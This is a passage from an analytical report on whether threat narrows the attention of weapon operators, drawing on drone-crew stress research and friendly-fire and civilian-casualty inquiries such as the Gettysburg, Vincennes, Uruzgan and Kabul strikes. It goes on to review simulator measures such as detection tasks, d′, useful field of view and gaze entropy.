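The most detailed accounts of how crews feel during strikes come from Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown armed drones. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators of the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper, all of whom had killed by remote control. (The sensor operator aims the camera and guides the weapon after the pilot releases it.) All but three had felt nervous before or during their first strike, with signs such as shaking hands, sweating or a racing heart. One had trouble pressing the buttons, and another could hardly talk. Some said they reacted this way during every strike.

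Three-quarters of the crew members said they had felt psychologically prepared for their first strike, but feeling prepared did not mean being calm. Practice did not prevent the reaction either, as one person whose hands shook estimated having taken about 1,000 practice shots. An Intercept article (2021) on two books about drone warfare also describes operators who felt physical stress during missions and a burst of adrenaline after shots that helped troops in combat.

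Danger to other people seems to affect crews' emotions. Crew members reported negative emotions after 28 percent of first strikes without special complications. The figure was 53 percent when friendly troops were in danger and 73 percent when a strike killed, or nearly killed, people the crew had not meant to hit. Campo did not publish the number of such strikes, and the groups were small.

Of the two higher figures, the one concerning troops is more relevant to attention than the one concerning civilian deaths. Crews know about the troops before firing, so fear for them could affect what the crews notice in time to act. But they may learn of a civilian death only afterwards, when distress can no longer make them miss a warning. All the accounts also rely on memory, although the crews could replay video of the strikes.

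Campo's interviews are strong evidence that physically safe crews become aroused during strikes. They don't show how aroused the crews were compared with people under fire, or whether the crews missed more than they would have when calm.

Measurements taken during remote missions have shown much milder stress. Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission*, studied six pilots and six sensor operators of Italian MQ-9s. Skin conductance and salivary amylase, an enzyme that increases under stress, rose during the flight. State anxiety rose from about 27 to 32 on a scale from 20 to 80. The shark film had raised students' state anxiety by about 15 points without making them more distractible.

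The mission apparently involved no strike, and Valenzano and colleagues did not test attention. Their abstract reports a stronger stress response in pilots, but their discussion reports it in sensor operators. When they separated the two jobs in the analysis, the change in skin conductance over time was no longer significant.

Other researchers have taken physical measurements in drone simulators, but they were studying workload. *Effect of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mission Difficulty Level on Pilot's Autonomic Nervous System* (Wojciechowski, Wojtowicz and Błaszczyk, 2025) reports heart and breathing measurements from 14 pilots, whose heart rates averaged about 60 beats per minute on easy missions. *Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation* (Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues, 2015) covers a similar subject. A pilot's heart may beat faster on a harder mission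 only because the pilot is busy.

### Strain that builds over months

Much of the research on drone crews concerns their mental health. A team from the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011. Nearly half of those flying combat missions reported high stress and exhaustion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress*. The team linked these symptoms more often to long and erratic schedules than to combat.

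Rates of mental illness vary between studies. The 2026 review cites a study in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were below the levels used for diagnosis.

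Some operators may also suffer moral injury, a lasting change in how a person functions after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with people in the Royal Air Force's Reaper squadrons. One sensor operator came home from a school trip where he had helped children canoe and climb. Eighteen hours later he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to stop it.

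These findings show that the work can harm drone crews despite their distance from the fighting, but they are not evidence of attentional narrowing. Acute arousal lasts for minutes and may affect what an operator sees during a strike, whereas moral injury may begin after the strike and last for years. An exhausted operator may miss a warning because of poor sleep, which shorter shifts would remedy better than a redesigned display. Post-traumatic stress can even make people hypervigilant, so that they keep looking around for danger.

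Chronic strain could still change how an operator reacts in an emergency. In Bukowski's experiment, students who had faced unsolvable problems became worse at learning where distractions were likely, without feeling more aroused. Repeatedly watching atrocities without being able to intervene might affect an operator similarly, but this is speculation.

### An experiment that could settle the question

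None of these studies of drone crews tested whether operators detect peripheral cues during a live or convincingly simulated engagement. Testing this would require working crews and a way to change what they fear without changing their workload.

Crews could fly the same simulated mission in four conditions. In the first, nothing would depend on the result. In the second, the operator would receive a mild electric shock if the enemy reached the simulated troops. In the third, a colleague who had agreed to take part would receive the shock instead, in view of the operator. In the fourth, senior officers would review the operator's decisions by name. The video, radio traffic and deadlines would be equally demanding in every condition.

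The third condition is the most important because it keeps the harm the same and changes only who suffers it. The experimenters would have to check that operators were about as anxious on their colleague's behalf as on their own. Otherwise, the operator's own shock might have a larger effect only because it frightened them more.

Each mission would include near and distant cues of both high and low priority, which other crews would have ranked beforehand. If narrowing requires personal danger, operators should miss distant or low-priority cues more often only when they themselves are threatened with a shock. If it doesn't, a threat to the colleague should have the same effect. Operators might also miss more cues of every kind, which would be general interference rather than narrowing.

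If threat raised misses of low-priority cues from 20 to 30 percent, an experiment would need about 290 such cues in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent responses. Thirty operators with ten cues each would provide 300. But responses from one person tend to be alike, and the cues would become less surprising with repetition, so using more operators would be safer.

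A colleague's mild shock is also much less serious than a death. If a thousand practice shots did not prepare someone for a real one, even a good simulation may underestimate the effect. Crews could therefore wear heart monitors and eye trackers on real missions, without adding a distracting task. The recordings would show whether crews look at fewer parts of the display as a strike approaches, and how closely the simulation matched real missions. They would not separate fear from workload, because both rise before a strike.

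## Which warnings weapon crews miss, and the record of real incidents

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the closest evidence about working crews comes from official inquiries into engagements that went wrong. An inquiry can usually establish which warnings were available, but has more difficulty establishing which ones the crew took in. The rival accounts of narrowing can help with this because they predict that crews will miss different warnings.

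### Five kinds of warning

The table covers five kinds of warning, roughly in order of how easily a threatened operator would lose them.

| Warning | Spatial tunnel vision | Easterbrook's hypothesis | Attentional control theory | Attentional tunneling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that never came | No prediction | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A notice that a sensor is degraded | Missed if off to the side | Missed if ranked low | Missed unless it flashes or sounds | Missed |
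| An altitude, speed or IFF reply that contradicts a track's label | Missed if in a distant panel | Used until arousal is high, if ranked high | Missed or checked late | Missed or explained away |
| A person entering at the edge of a video frame | Missed | Missed unless looking for bystanders is part of the task | Noticed if the movement stands out | Missed while a box or crosshair holds attention |
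| A spoken order to cease fire | No prediction | Missed if ranked low because it is rare | Noticed if loud | Missed if the operator is absorbed in the display |

A missing reply is the easiest warning to overlook because nothing appears on the screen to attract attention. The operator has to remember that a reply was due and check for it. Even calm people find absences hard to spot. In experiments that Anne Treisman and Janet Souther published in 1985, people found a circle with a line through it almost at once among plain circles, but they had to check the circles more or less one by one to find a plain circle among circles with lines.

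All the accounts can explain why an operator misses a small, steady fault notice at the edge of a console, so such a miss doesn't favour any of them. Missing the notice can be dangerous because the notice changes what other cues mean. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten approaching objects is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never answer the IFF query, and jets fail to answer 10 percent of the time when the ship's equipment works. An object that doesn't answer then has a 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53 percent, probability of being a missile. If a fault stops the ship from recognising 80 percent of the jets, the probability falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 12 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the probability that an object that doesn't answer is a missile.

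An operator who treats altitude as part of identifying an aircraft is less likely to miss a reading that contradicts the aircraft's label. Once the operator considers the label settled, altitude becomes a lower priority. Wickens's definition of attentional tunneling includes staying with one explanation for too long, so an operator may also read the altitude correctly and find a reason to dismiss it.

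The accounts differ most on the last two rows. Movement tends to attract the eye, which might help an anxious operator notice somebody walking into the frame, but from a drone's height that person may be only a few pixels tall. A loud order should also attract attention, but auditory exclusion in police shootings suggests that a crew could still fail to hear it. Nobody has tested all five kinds of warning on the same crews, so the order of the rows is a judgement.

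### What an inquiry can establish

None of the inquiries described here measured the crews' attention. Investigators had system recordings, video, transcripts and interviews but no eye-tracking data, so they could seldom tell whether a crew had missed a warning, misread it or decided it was wrong.

Investigators also study only the engagements that went wrong. Crews who shoot down a real missile may overlook just as many fault notices, but nobody checks what they missed. If these crews do overlook as many, missed notices explain little about why other engagements went wrong.

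### The Gettysburg and its own fighters

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it, and both survived. The second missile narrowly missed the other jet and fell into the sea. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

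The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had made its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official told TWZ for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

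The Gettysburg's crew knew little about their own side's plans. The ship had rejoined the group three days before and had operated with it on just seven of the previous 45 days. Its officers did not help plan the strikes. Members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

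Several things then went wrong as the jets came home. A new shift was taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning. The ship's IFF equipment was also faulty. (The Aviationist's article also says that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to square with this list.)

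Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it failed for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, according to Air Force Times, but investigators still listed a fault in the messages that report where friendly aircraft are.

The IFF equipment had failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not matching replies to the right tracks. Several sailors told investigators that such faults were frequent. Yet the people on watch did not know the equipment was failing that night, because nobody had properly reported the problem up the chain of command.

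The returning jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and concluded that these two were cruise missiles. The captain ordered the first launch. The ship fired at the second jet 92 seconds later and was about to fire at a third when somebody on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025).

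Other people had already realised that something was wrong. At about the time of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, where the Gettysburg had reported a missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the strike group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order in the first minute and a half could have prevented the second launch.

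| Information | Whether it reached the people on watch | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The IFF equipment was faulty | Apparently not, although other sailors knew of frequent faults | They trusted it |
| Friendly jets were still returning | Only partly, because they did not understand the plan | They believed that all the jets had landed |
| The two tracks were friendly | Some evidence was available | They took the tracks for missiles |
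| Others were calling for a cease-fire | Uncertain | They ignored the calls or did not hear them |
| Somebody on board shouted "abort" | Yes | They stopped the third engagement |

Attentional narrowing could explain some of this. The crew thought missiles were about to hit them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown them that the jets were friendly. Investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's understanding, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. But that phrase could equally refer to tiredness, since some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours.

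It is also unclear why the crew did not heed the calls. They may not have heard them, which could be due to auditory exclusion, the noise of several circuits or a bad connection. Or they may have heard the calls and ignored them, in which case better hearing would not have helped. The shout of "abort" did get through to people in the same room and under the same threat. It may have worked because it was loud and close, or because the crew had begun to doubt themselves by the third engagement.

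The IFF fault seems to be mainly a failure of communication. If the outgoing shift did not mention it and the screen showed no clear notice, a calm supervisor would have made the same mistake. As in the invented example above, the crew would then have treated a missing reply as strong evidence when it was almost worthless.

According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew apparently trusted the equipment to mark every friendly aircraft and took a missing mark as a sign of danger. This was an unusual form of automation bias, because the tracks had no "hostile" label for the crew to accept.

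The investigators concluded that the captain of the Gettysburg had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help him regain it. Situational awareness means understanding what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have argued that saying somebody lost situational awareness renames the error without explaining it. The captain may have lacked it because he looked at too little or because his instruments were wrong.

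Investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, which counts against the idea that events simply moved too fast. But the information was spread among many people on different ships, and attentional narrowing concerns what one person takes in. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" as causes. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be wrong. The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman’s Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) likewise mentions people who had noticed a problem but did not voice their concerns.

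The Navy has since spent $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, which controls the cruiser's air defences. Officials told reporters that the problem with identification friend or foe (IFF) also affected other ships. Fixing that problem may do more to prevent a similar incident than any change to how crews divide their attention.

### A missing reply in 2003

A US Patriot missile battery made a similar mistake in March 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators thought they were the target. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was probably not working, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS. A Royal Air Force inquiry also criticised the criteria for classifying missiles and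 the unrealistic training. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

CAPSS suggests that if the operators had deliberately paused, the system might have corrected its classification, or they might have identified the aircraft by other means. This supports making a check part of the firing procedure. Waiting would have given the operators more evidence without requiring them to notice anything subtle. But they had very little time and believed a missile was coming at them, which makes a pause hard to enforce by training alone.

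Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On 4 December, an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The military is still investigating the cause, so the loss is not yet evidence about attention.

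### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first learned that the plane might be a threat.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. Several crew members nevertheless remembered reports that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

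The large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position, but its altitude appeared only as a number on small readouts at the consoles. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and suggested that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

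The crew had other misleading evidence. One operator reported an IFF code that they associated with F-14s, although the recordings showed no such code from the airliner. Investigators thought the equipment was probably still set to the airport's range and had picked up a military aircraft there. The airliner also did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which the crew took as a sign of hostility. Some warnings were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them.

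Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. He used the last term to mean that people unconsciously distorted information to fit what they expected. Of the official findings described here, this comes closest to a diagnosis of attentional narrowing, and it was part of the reason the Navy funded research on decisions under stress. Fogarty was still interpreting recordings and interviews, because nobody knows where the operators were looking.

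Narrowing also explains only part of the error. An operator whose attention has narrowed might fail to look at the altitude, but somebody on the Vincennes reported wrong altitudes. That person may have misread the figures because they expected an attack. Later analysts proposed that the operator had instead entered an outdated track number. The airliner's track number changed during the engagement, and the system gave the old number to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending, so anyone who entered it would have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. Crowe's suggestion would help with a misreading, but it might not help an operator who had called up the wrong track.

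The captain heard at least one warning. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. He may have had no attention left to consider it, or he may have weighed it against the reports of a diving fighter and rejected it, which would not have been absurd given what he was being told.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat. He was not in a gun battle, which fits the view that stress contributed. But the two captains also had different teams and different assumptions about what an F-14 could do to a ship, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stress.

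### The children at Uruzgan

The Uruzgan strike differs from the naval cases because the drone crew was in no danger and had plenty of time. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than three hours. The crew believed the vehicles carried insurgents planning to attack American special forces, who were operating some distance away. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed between 15 and 23 civilians, depending on the count.

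Analysts in Florida assigned to watch the same video reported by typed chat that they could see at least one child. The transcript shows that the Predator crew doubted this and complained that the analysts were too quick to see children. The description later changed to "adolescent", and the crew remarked that an adolescent with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the time of the strike, the vehicles were also driving away from the troops, which did not fit an attack on them very well.

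Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew. He found that they ignored or played down evidence that the vehicles were not a hostile force. He also criticised command posts for failing to analyse the information and pass it on to the ground commander.

The crew received a warning about the children in words and argued with it, so the children were not a cue at the edge of the frame that everybody missed. Attentional tunneling, in the sense of clinging to one explanation, describes this fairly well, but spatial tunnel vision does not. Acute fear is unlikely to explain a belief that lasted for hours, although a wish to protect the troops may have sustained it.

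The women in the vehicles are a better example of a missed cue. The crew seem to have recognised them only after the missiles hit, when survivors were standing in the open. Before that, the vehicles and the poor image may have hidden them. If the women were out of sight inside the vehicles, closer attention to the display would not have revealed them.

The ambiguous word "adolescent" contributed to the error. It can mean a boy of 12 or a man of 19, so each person who passed it on could take it to mean what they expected. If the analysts had given an estimated age, the crew would have had less room to reinterpret the report.

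### The child in the courtyard at Kabul

Video from the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 showed a child whom the people conducting the strike apparently missed. The strike, during the American evacuation, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Analysts had a report that the next attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

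Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and told reporters that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. He and his team were looking for a child and could replay the video, whereas the people conducting the strike saw it once while deciding when to fire.

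Two minutes was long enough to cancel the strike, so noticing the child could have saved ten lives. The failure resembles inattentional blindness, which also affects calm people, and the same error could have occurred without any fear of another bombing. The child was close to the target, so a narrowed visual field is an unlikely cause.

Said attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Analysts had watched the driver load containers that they thought held explosives but that probably held water. By the time the car reached the courtyard, the team was looking for the right moment to strike and had much less reason to look for evidence that its belief was wrong.

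His recommendations included assigning people to challenge the team's conclusions during a strike. This would probably have helped more than a bigger screen, because looking for bystanders would have been someone's main task rather than a secondary task for everyone. Emphasising the side lights helped people in Bursill's hot room in much the same way.

People chose the target in both the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, and neither strike involved an autonomous weapon. The strikes are therefore better evidence about an operator who has to approve each engagement than about one who can only veto it.

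### When crews take an enemy for a friend

Crews also sometimes fail to respond to a real attack. On 17 May 1987, a year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not expect Iraq to attack, and did not defend the ship in time. Officers in the Gulf in 1988 knew what had happened to the Stark, which gave them a reason to fire early.

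On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. American officials first told reporters that the defenders may have mistaken it for one of their own drones returning at about the same time, which would mean that somebody misinterpreted a track. Later reports suggested that it flew too low for the base to detect, in which case the defenders had no cue to notice.

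Threat does not explain either error well, because people who think an approaching aircraft is friendly have no reason to fear it. Crews who settle early on a wrong identity can therefore overlook contradictory evidence even when they are calm, and some of what looks like fear on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg may have had the same cause.

These cases also show the limits of what a designer can do about friendly fire. A console that paused an engagement whenever the identity data conflicted might have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. But if a real cruise missile had produced the same conflict, the pause could have used up the only seconds the ship had to fire.

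## Measuring attentional narrowing in simulators

In a simulator, experimenters can record what crews look at and notice, which nobody had done for the crews in these incidents. However, no instrument measures attentional narrowing directly, and researchers developed several of the commonly used instruments for other purposes, such as measuring a driver's mental workload.

### Signals to detect during another task

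In a peripheral detection task, people do a main task and press a button whenever a light to the side comes on. The experimenter computes the hit rate (the share of signals detected) and the average response time. The men in Weltman's fake pressure chamber did this kind of task.

Driving researchers have a standardised version called the detection response task. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016) specifies a signal of up to a second, at random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, from a small red light or a vibrating motor worn on the body. A button press counts as a hit between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. Drivers do the test with and without a second task, such as using a voice-controlled radio, and the difference in performance indicates how much mental capacity the second task uses.

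The test does not show whether a driver is safe. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little mental effort but greatly raises the risk of a crash. An operator staring at the wrong part of a console might also score well.

Response times can mislead too, because the average includes only hits. Suppose a calm operator answers eight signals in 500 milliseconds each and two in 1,500, for an average of 700. Under threat, the operator answers the same eight just as quickly but misses the other two. The average falls to 500, so the operator seems faster despite detecting fewer signals.

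The test also takes up some of the attention it is meant to measure. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, describe an experiment in which drivers tried to hold a constant speed on a simulated motorway. Their acceleration varied more when they also had to respond to signals, whether lights, vibrations or sounds. Frequent button presses in the main task are a further problem, because the operator's hand may be busy when the signal comes.

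Stojmenova and Sodnik also point out that the peripheral detection task does not measure the width of the visual field. A driver may miss the light because they have turned their head. The standard test can avoid this with a light mounted on the head, but a light at one fixed angle can't show whether misses increase with distance.

A weapon engagement may also be too short for the test. With a signal every four seconds on average, a 20-second engagement contains about five, so one miss lowers the hit rate by about 20 percentage points. The test signals are also frequent and meaningless, whereas a fault in the IFF equipment is rare and important. Hockey's experiments suggest that people treat likely and unlikely signals differently.

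### Sensitivity and readiness to respond

A high hit rate may only mean that somebody presses the button at the slightest excuse. Researchers therefore often compute sensitivity, which also takes account of false alarms:

*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

*Z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a calm operator detects 80 percent of real warnings and reports a warning 10 percent of the time when there is none. Their *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. Under threat, they detect 90 percent of real warnings but report a warning 40 percent of the time when there is none, so their *d*′ falls to 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. They catch more warnings but are worse at telling warnings from harmless events.

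The standard detection response task has no trials without a signal, so it does not give a false-alarm rate in this sense. A weapon simulation could provide one by including harmless changes that look like warnings, such as a track whose altitude flickers and then returns to normal.

In *From balance to perception*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used *d*′ to study monitoring under time pressure. They showed 98 graduate students a mock radar screen with four or eight aircraft. The students judged whether each scene was dangerous under any of three rules, which concerned conflicting headings, an altitude of 600 feet or less, and flight towards restricted airspace. Those under time pressure had three seconds for each scene.

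Time pressure greatly reduced sensitivity. But the score combined all three rules, so it can't show whether the students got worse at applying all of them or stopped checking one, such as the altitude limit. Scoring each rule separately would test priority narrowing better.

Before the radar task, the study also measured students' attentional breadth by having them estimate the number of dots on a screen. Students with greater breadth did better with four aircraft. With eight, one analysis found no reliable link between breadth and performance, but a second analysis did. For that second analysis, the paper reports the same breadth figures to three decimal places for the four- and eight-aircraft versions, which may be a copying error. The students did not repeat the dot test under pressure, so the study does not show that pressure narrowed their attention.

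### The useful field of view

The useful field of view (UFOV) is the area from which a person can take in information without moving their eyes or head. The UFOV test is widely used with older drivers. *Different deployments of attentional breadth selectively predict UFOV task performance* (Wyche, Edwards and Goodhew, 2024) describes its three parts. In the first, a vehicle appears briefly in the middle of the screen, and the person must say whether it was a car or a truck. In the second, they must also locate a car that appears at the same moment in one of eight surrounding positions. The third adds distracting shapes. The computer adjusts how long the images appear to find the duration at which the person is right about 75 percent of the time.

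The result is therefore a time in milliseconds, not a width. Early versions varied the distance of the outer car, but the current one keeps it fixed. *The functional relevance of visuospatial processing speed across the lifespan* explains that people who can process objects farther out in a given time also tend to process objects at a given distance faster. That may justify the change when the test is used to assess drivers, whose risk of crashing it predicts. But a frightened operator who scores worse might have become slower without losing any peripheral vision.

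The ordinary test also interrupts the operator's task. *Creating a new dynamic measure of the useful field of view* (Ringer, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a version for simulators that uses a gaze-contingent display. An eye tracker follows the person's gaze, and the computer places a striped patch at a chosen distance from where they are looking. The person reports which way the stripes lean. *Measuring The Useful Field Of View During Simulated Driving With Gaze-Contingent Displays* (Gaspar, Ward and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the method can detect brief changes caused by mental load.

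Patches farther from the point of gaze should also be larger, because eyesight is less sharp there. Ringer, Throneburg and colleagues (2016), in *Impairing the useful field of view in natural scenes*, note that most research on tunnel vision has not allowed for this. On a weapon display, the patches might cover symbols or look like part of the scenario, so an experimenter would have to place them carefully.

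### What eye tracking records

An eye tracker records many times a second where the eyes point. Software identifies fixations, the moments when the eyes stay almost still, and assigns each one to an area of the display. Dwell time is the total time spent looking at an area. Researchers usually measure the spread of fixations as the standard deviation of their positions, and a smaller value means the fixations were closer together.

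A small gaze spread does not prove that somebody is afraid. According to *Obstacle Avoidance, Visual Detection Performance, and Eye-Scanning Behavior of Glaucoma Patients*, Engström and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator looked more at the centre of the road when they also did a memory task with sounds. Spread also depends on what is on the display. An operator following one fast track across the whole map may have a large spread yet look at nothing else.

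Gaze entropy avoids this problem by measuring how evenly a person divides their looking among areas:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of looking time spent on each area, and *H* is in bits. With four areas, *H* ranges from 0, if the person looks at only one, to 2, if they look at all four for equal time. The table gives invented figures for an air-defence supervisor before and during an attack.

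| Area | Share before | −*p* log₂ *p* | Share during | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map with hostile symbol | 40% | 0.529 | 80% | 0.258 |
| Track table | 30% | 0.521 | 5% | 0.216 |
| Camera feed | 20% | 0.464 | 10% | 0.332 |
| Status panel | 10% | 0.332 | 5% | 0.216 |
| **Total (*H*)** | | **1.846** | | **1.022** |

Entropy falls by almost half, which suggests narrowing, but the result depends on how the researcher divides the screen. If the researcher splits the map into two areas and the supervisor looks equally at both, entropy during the attack is 0.8 bits higher, at 1.82 bits, even though the supervisor's gaze is the same. Researchers should therefore define the areas before they see the data.

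The formula also doesn't account for which area gets the attention. A supervisor who spent 80 percent of an attack looking at the status panel could have the same entropy as one who spent it on the map. The order in which a supervisor looks at the areas doesn't affect the result either. A related measure, transition entropy, uses the probabilities of moving from each area to the others, so it distinguishes a regular scan from erratic jumping. It needs more data, because four areas allow 12 moves and a 20-second engagement may contain only a few of each.

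*Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019) explored a measure based on gaze direction that does not require dividing the display into areas. The measure indicates whether gaze varies similarly over short and long periods. The experiment involved only 13 people in a cockpit-like task, too few to establish a standard for other displays.

### Looking without noticing

The supervisor in the table might also have been right to concentrate on the map. If they had checked the track table a moment earlier and nothing in it could have changed since, another look would have wasted time. Higher entropy can also accompany worse performance. In Vine's study, threatened pilots looked at more of the cockpit than calm pilots did, but flew less accurately. An experimenter therefore needs to know which information mattered at each moment and whether the operator used it.

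The clearest evidence comes from combining gaze with the operator's response to a warning.

| | Operator responded | Operator did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked at the warning** | Probably noticed it | Failed to notice it, misread it or dismissed it |
| **Did not look at it** | Noticed it from the corner of the eye or heard about it | Probably missed it |

The top right cell, which includes some of the errors suspected on the Vincennes, is the hardest to interpret. Measurement error makes it harder, because a one-degree error in eye tracking is about 1.2 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away, enough to mistake a look at a hostile symbol for a look at the altitude figure beside it.

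Asking people why they looked somewhere is of limited use. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) had 12 people watch eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots, with three camera views of each. The participants then replayed some of their own gaze shifts and explained them. One participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had created a false memory.

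The study also calculated how strongly each kind of robot activity attracted attention. If an activity takes up 10 percent of the time but receives 20 percent of the gaze shifts from one robot to the other, its score is 2. Precise gripper movements scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. A weapons programme could calculate the same score for a changing altitude or a fault light.

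The researchers hope to build an attention profile of each operator and adapt the robots' behaviour to it. The profiles reflect the scene as well as the person, because people who watched the same scenario agreed much more about which actions drew their gaze (0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the whole group did (0.24). The participants had also been told to talk to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. A profile recorded in calm conditions might not predict what an operator does under attack.

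### Detecting tunneling automatically

Researchers in Toulouse have tried to detect attentional tunneling from bodily measurements. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) used the eye movements of people supervising a robot. The group's 2014 paper, *Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator–Automation Interactions*, presented a formal method that added other measurements.

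They collected data from 23 people in an experiment designed to provoke tunneling, and used data from 18 of them to train a neuro-fuzzy classifier, which learns "if–then" rules with graded terms instead of sharp limits. One such rule might be that tunneling is likely if the eyes seldom move between areas and each fixation is long. Unlike with many other classifiers, researchers can read the rules and check whether they make sense. The group found that the rules agreed with earlier research on tunneling.

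The classifier also worked on data from four people it had not been trained on, but that is a very small test of its accuracy. Even if it had judged all four correctly, a method that was right for only 47 percent of people would also get all four right one time in 20. A classifier may also learn to recognise the part of the mission in which tunneling usually occurs, instead of tunneling itself. Testing it on a different mission would help rule this out.

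If tunneling is rare, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose operators tunnel 5 percent of the time, and a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of tunneling and 90 percent of normal attention. In 1,000 short periods, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are wrong. This would be a serious drawback for a console that changed its display at every alarm.

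### Asking operators what they know

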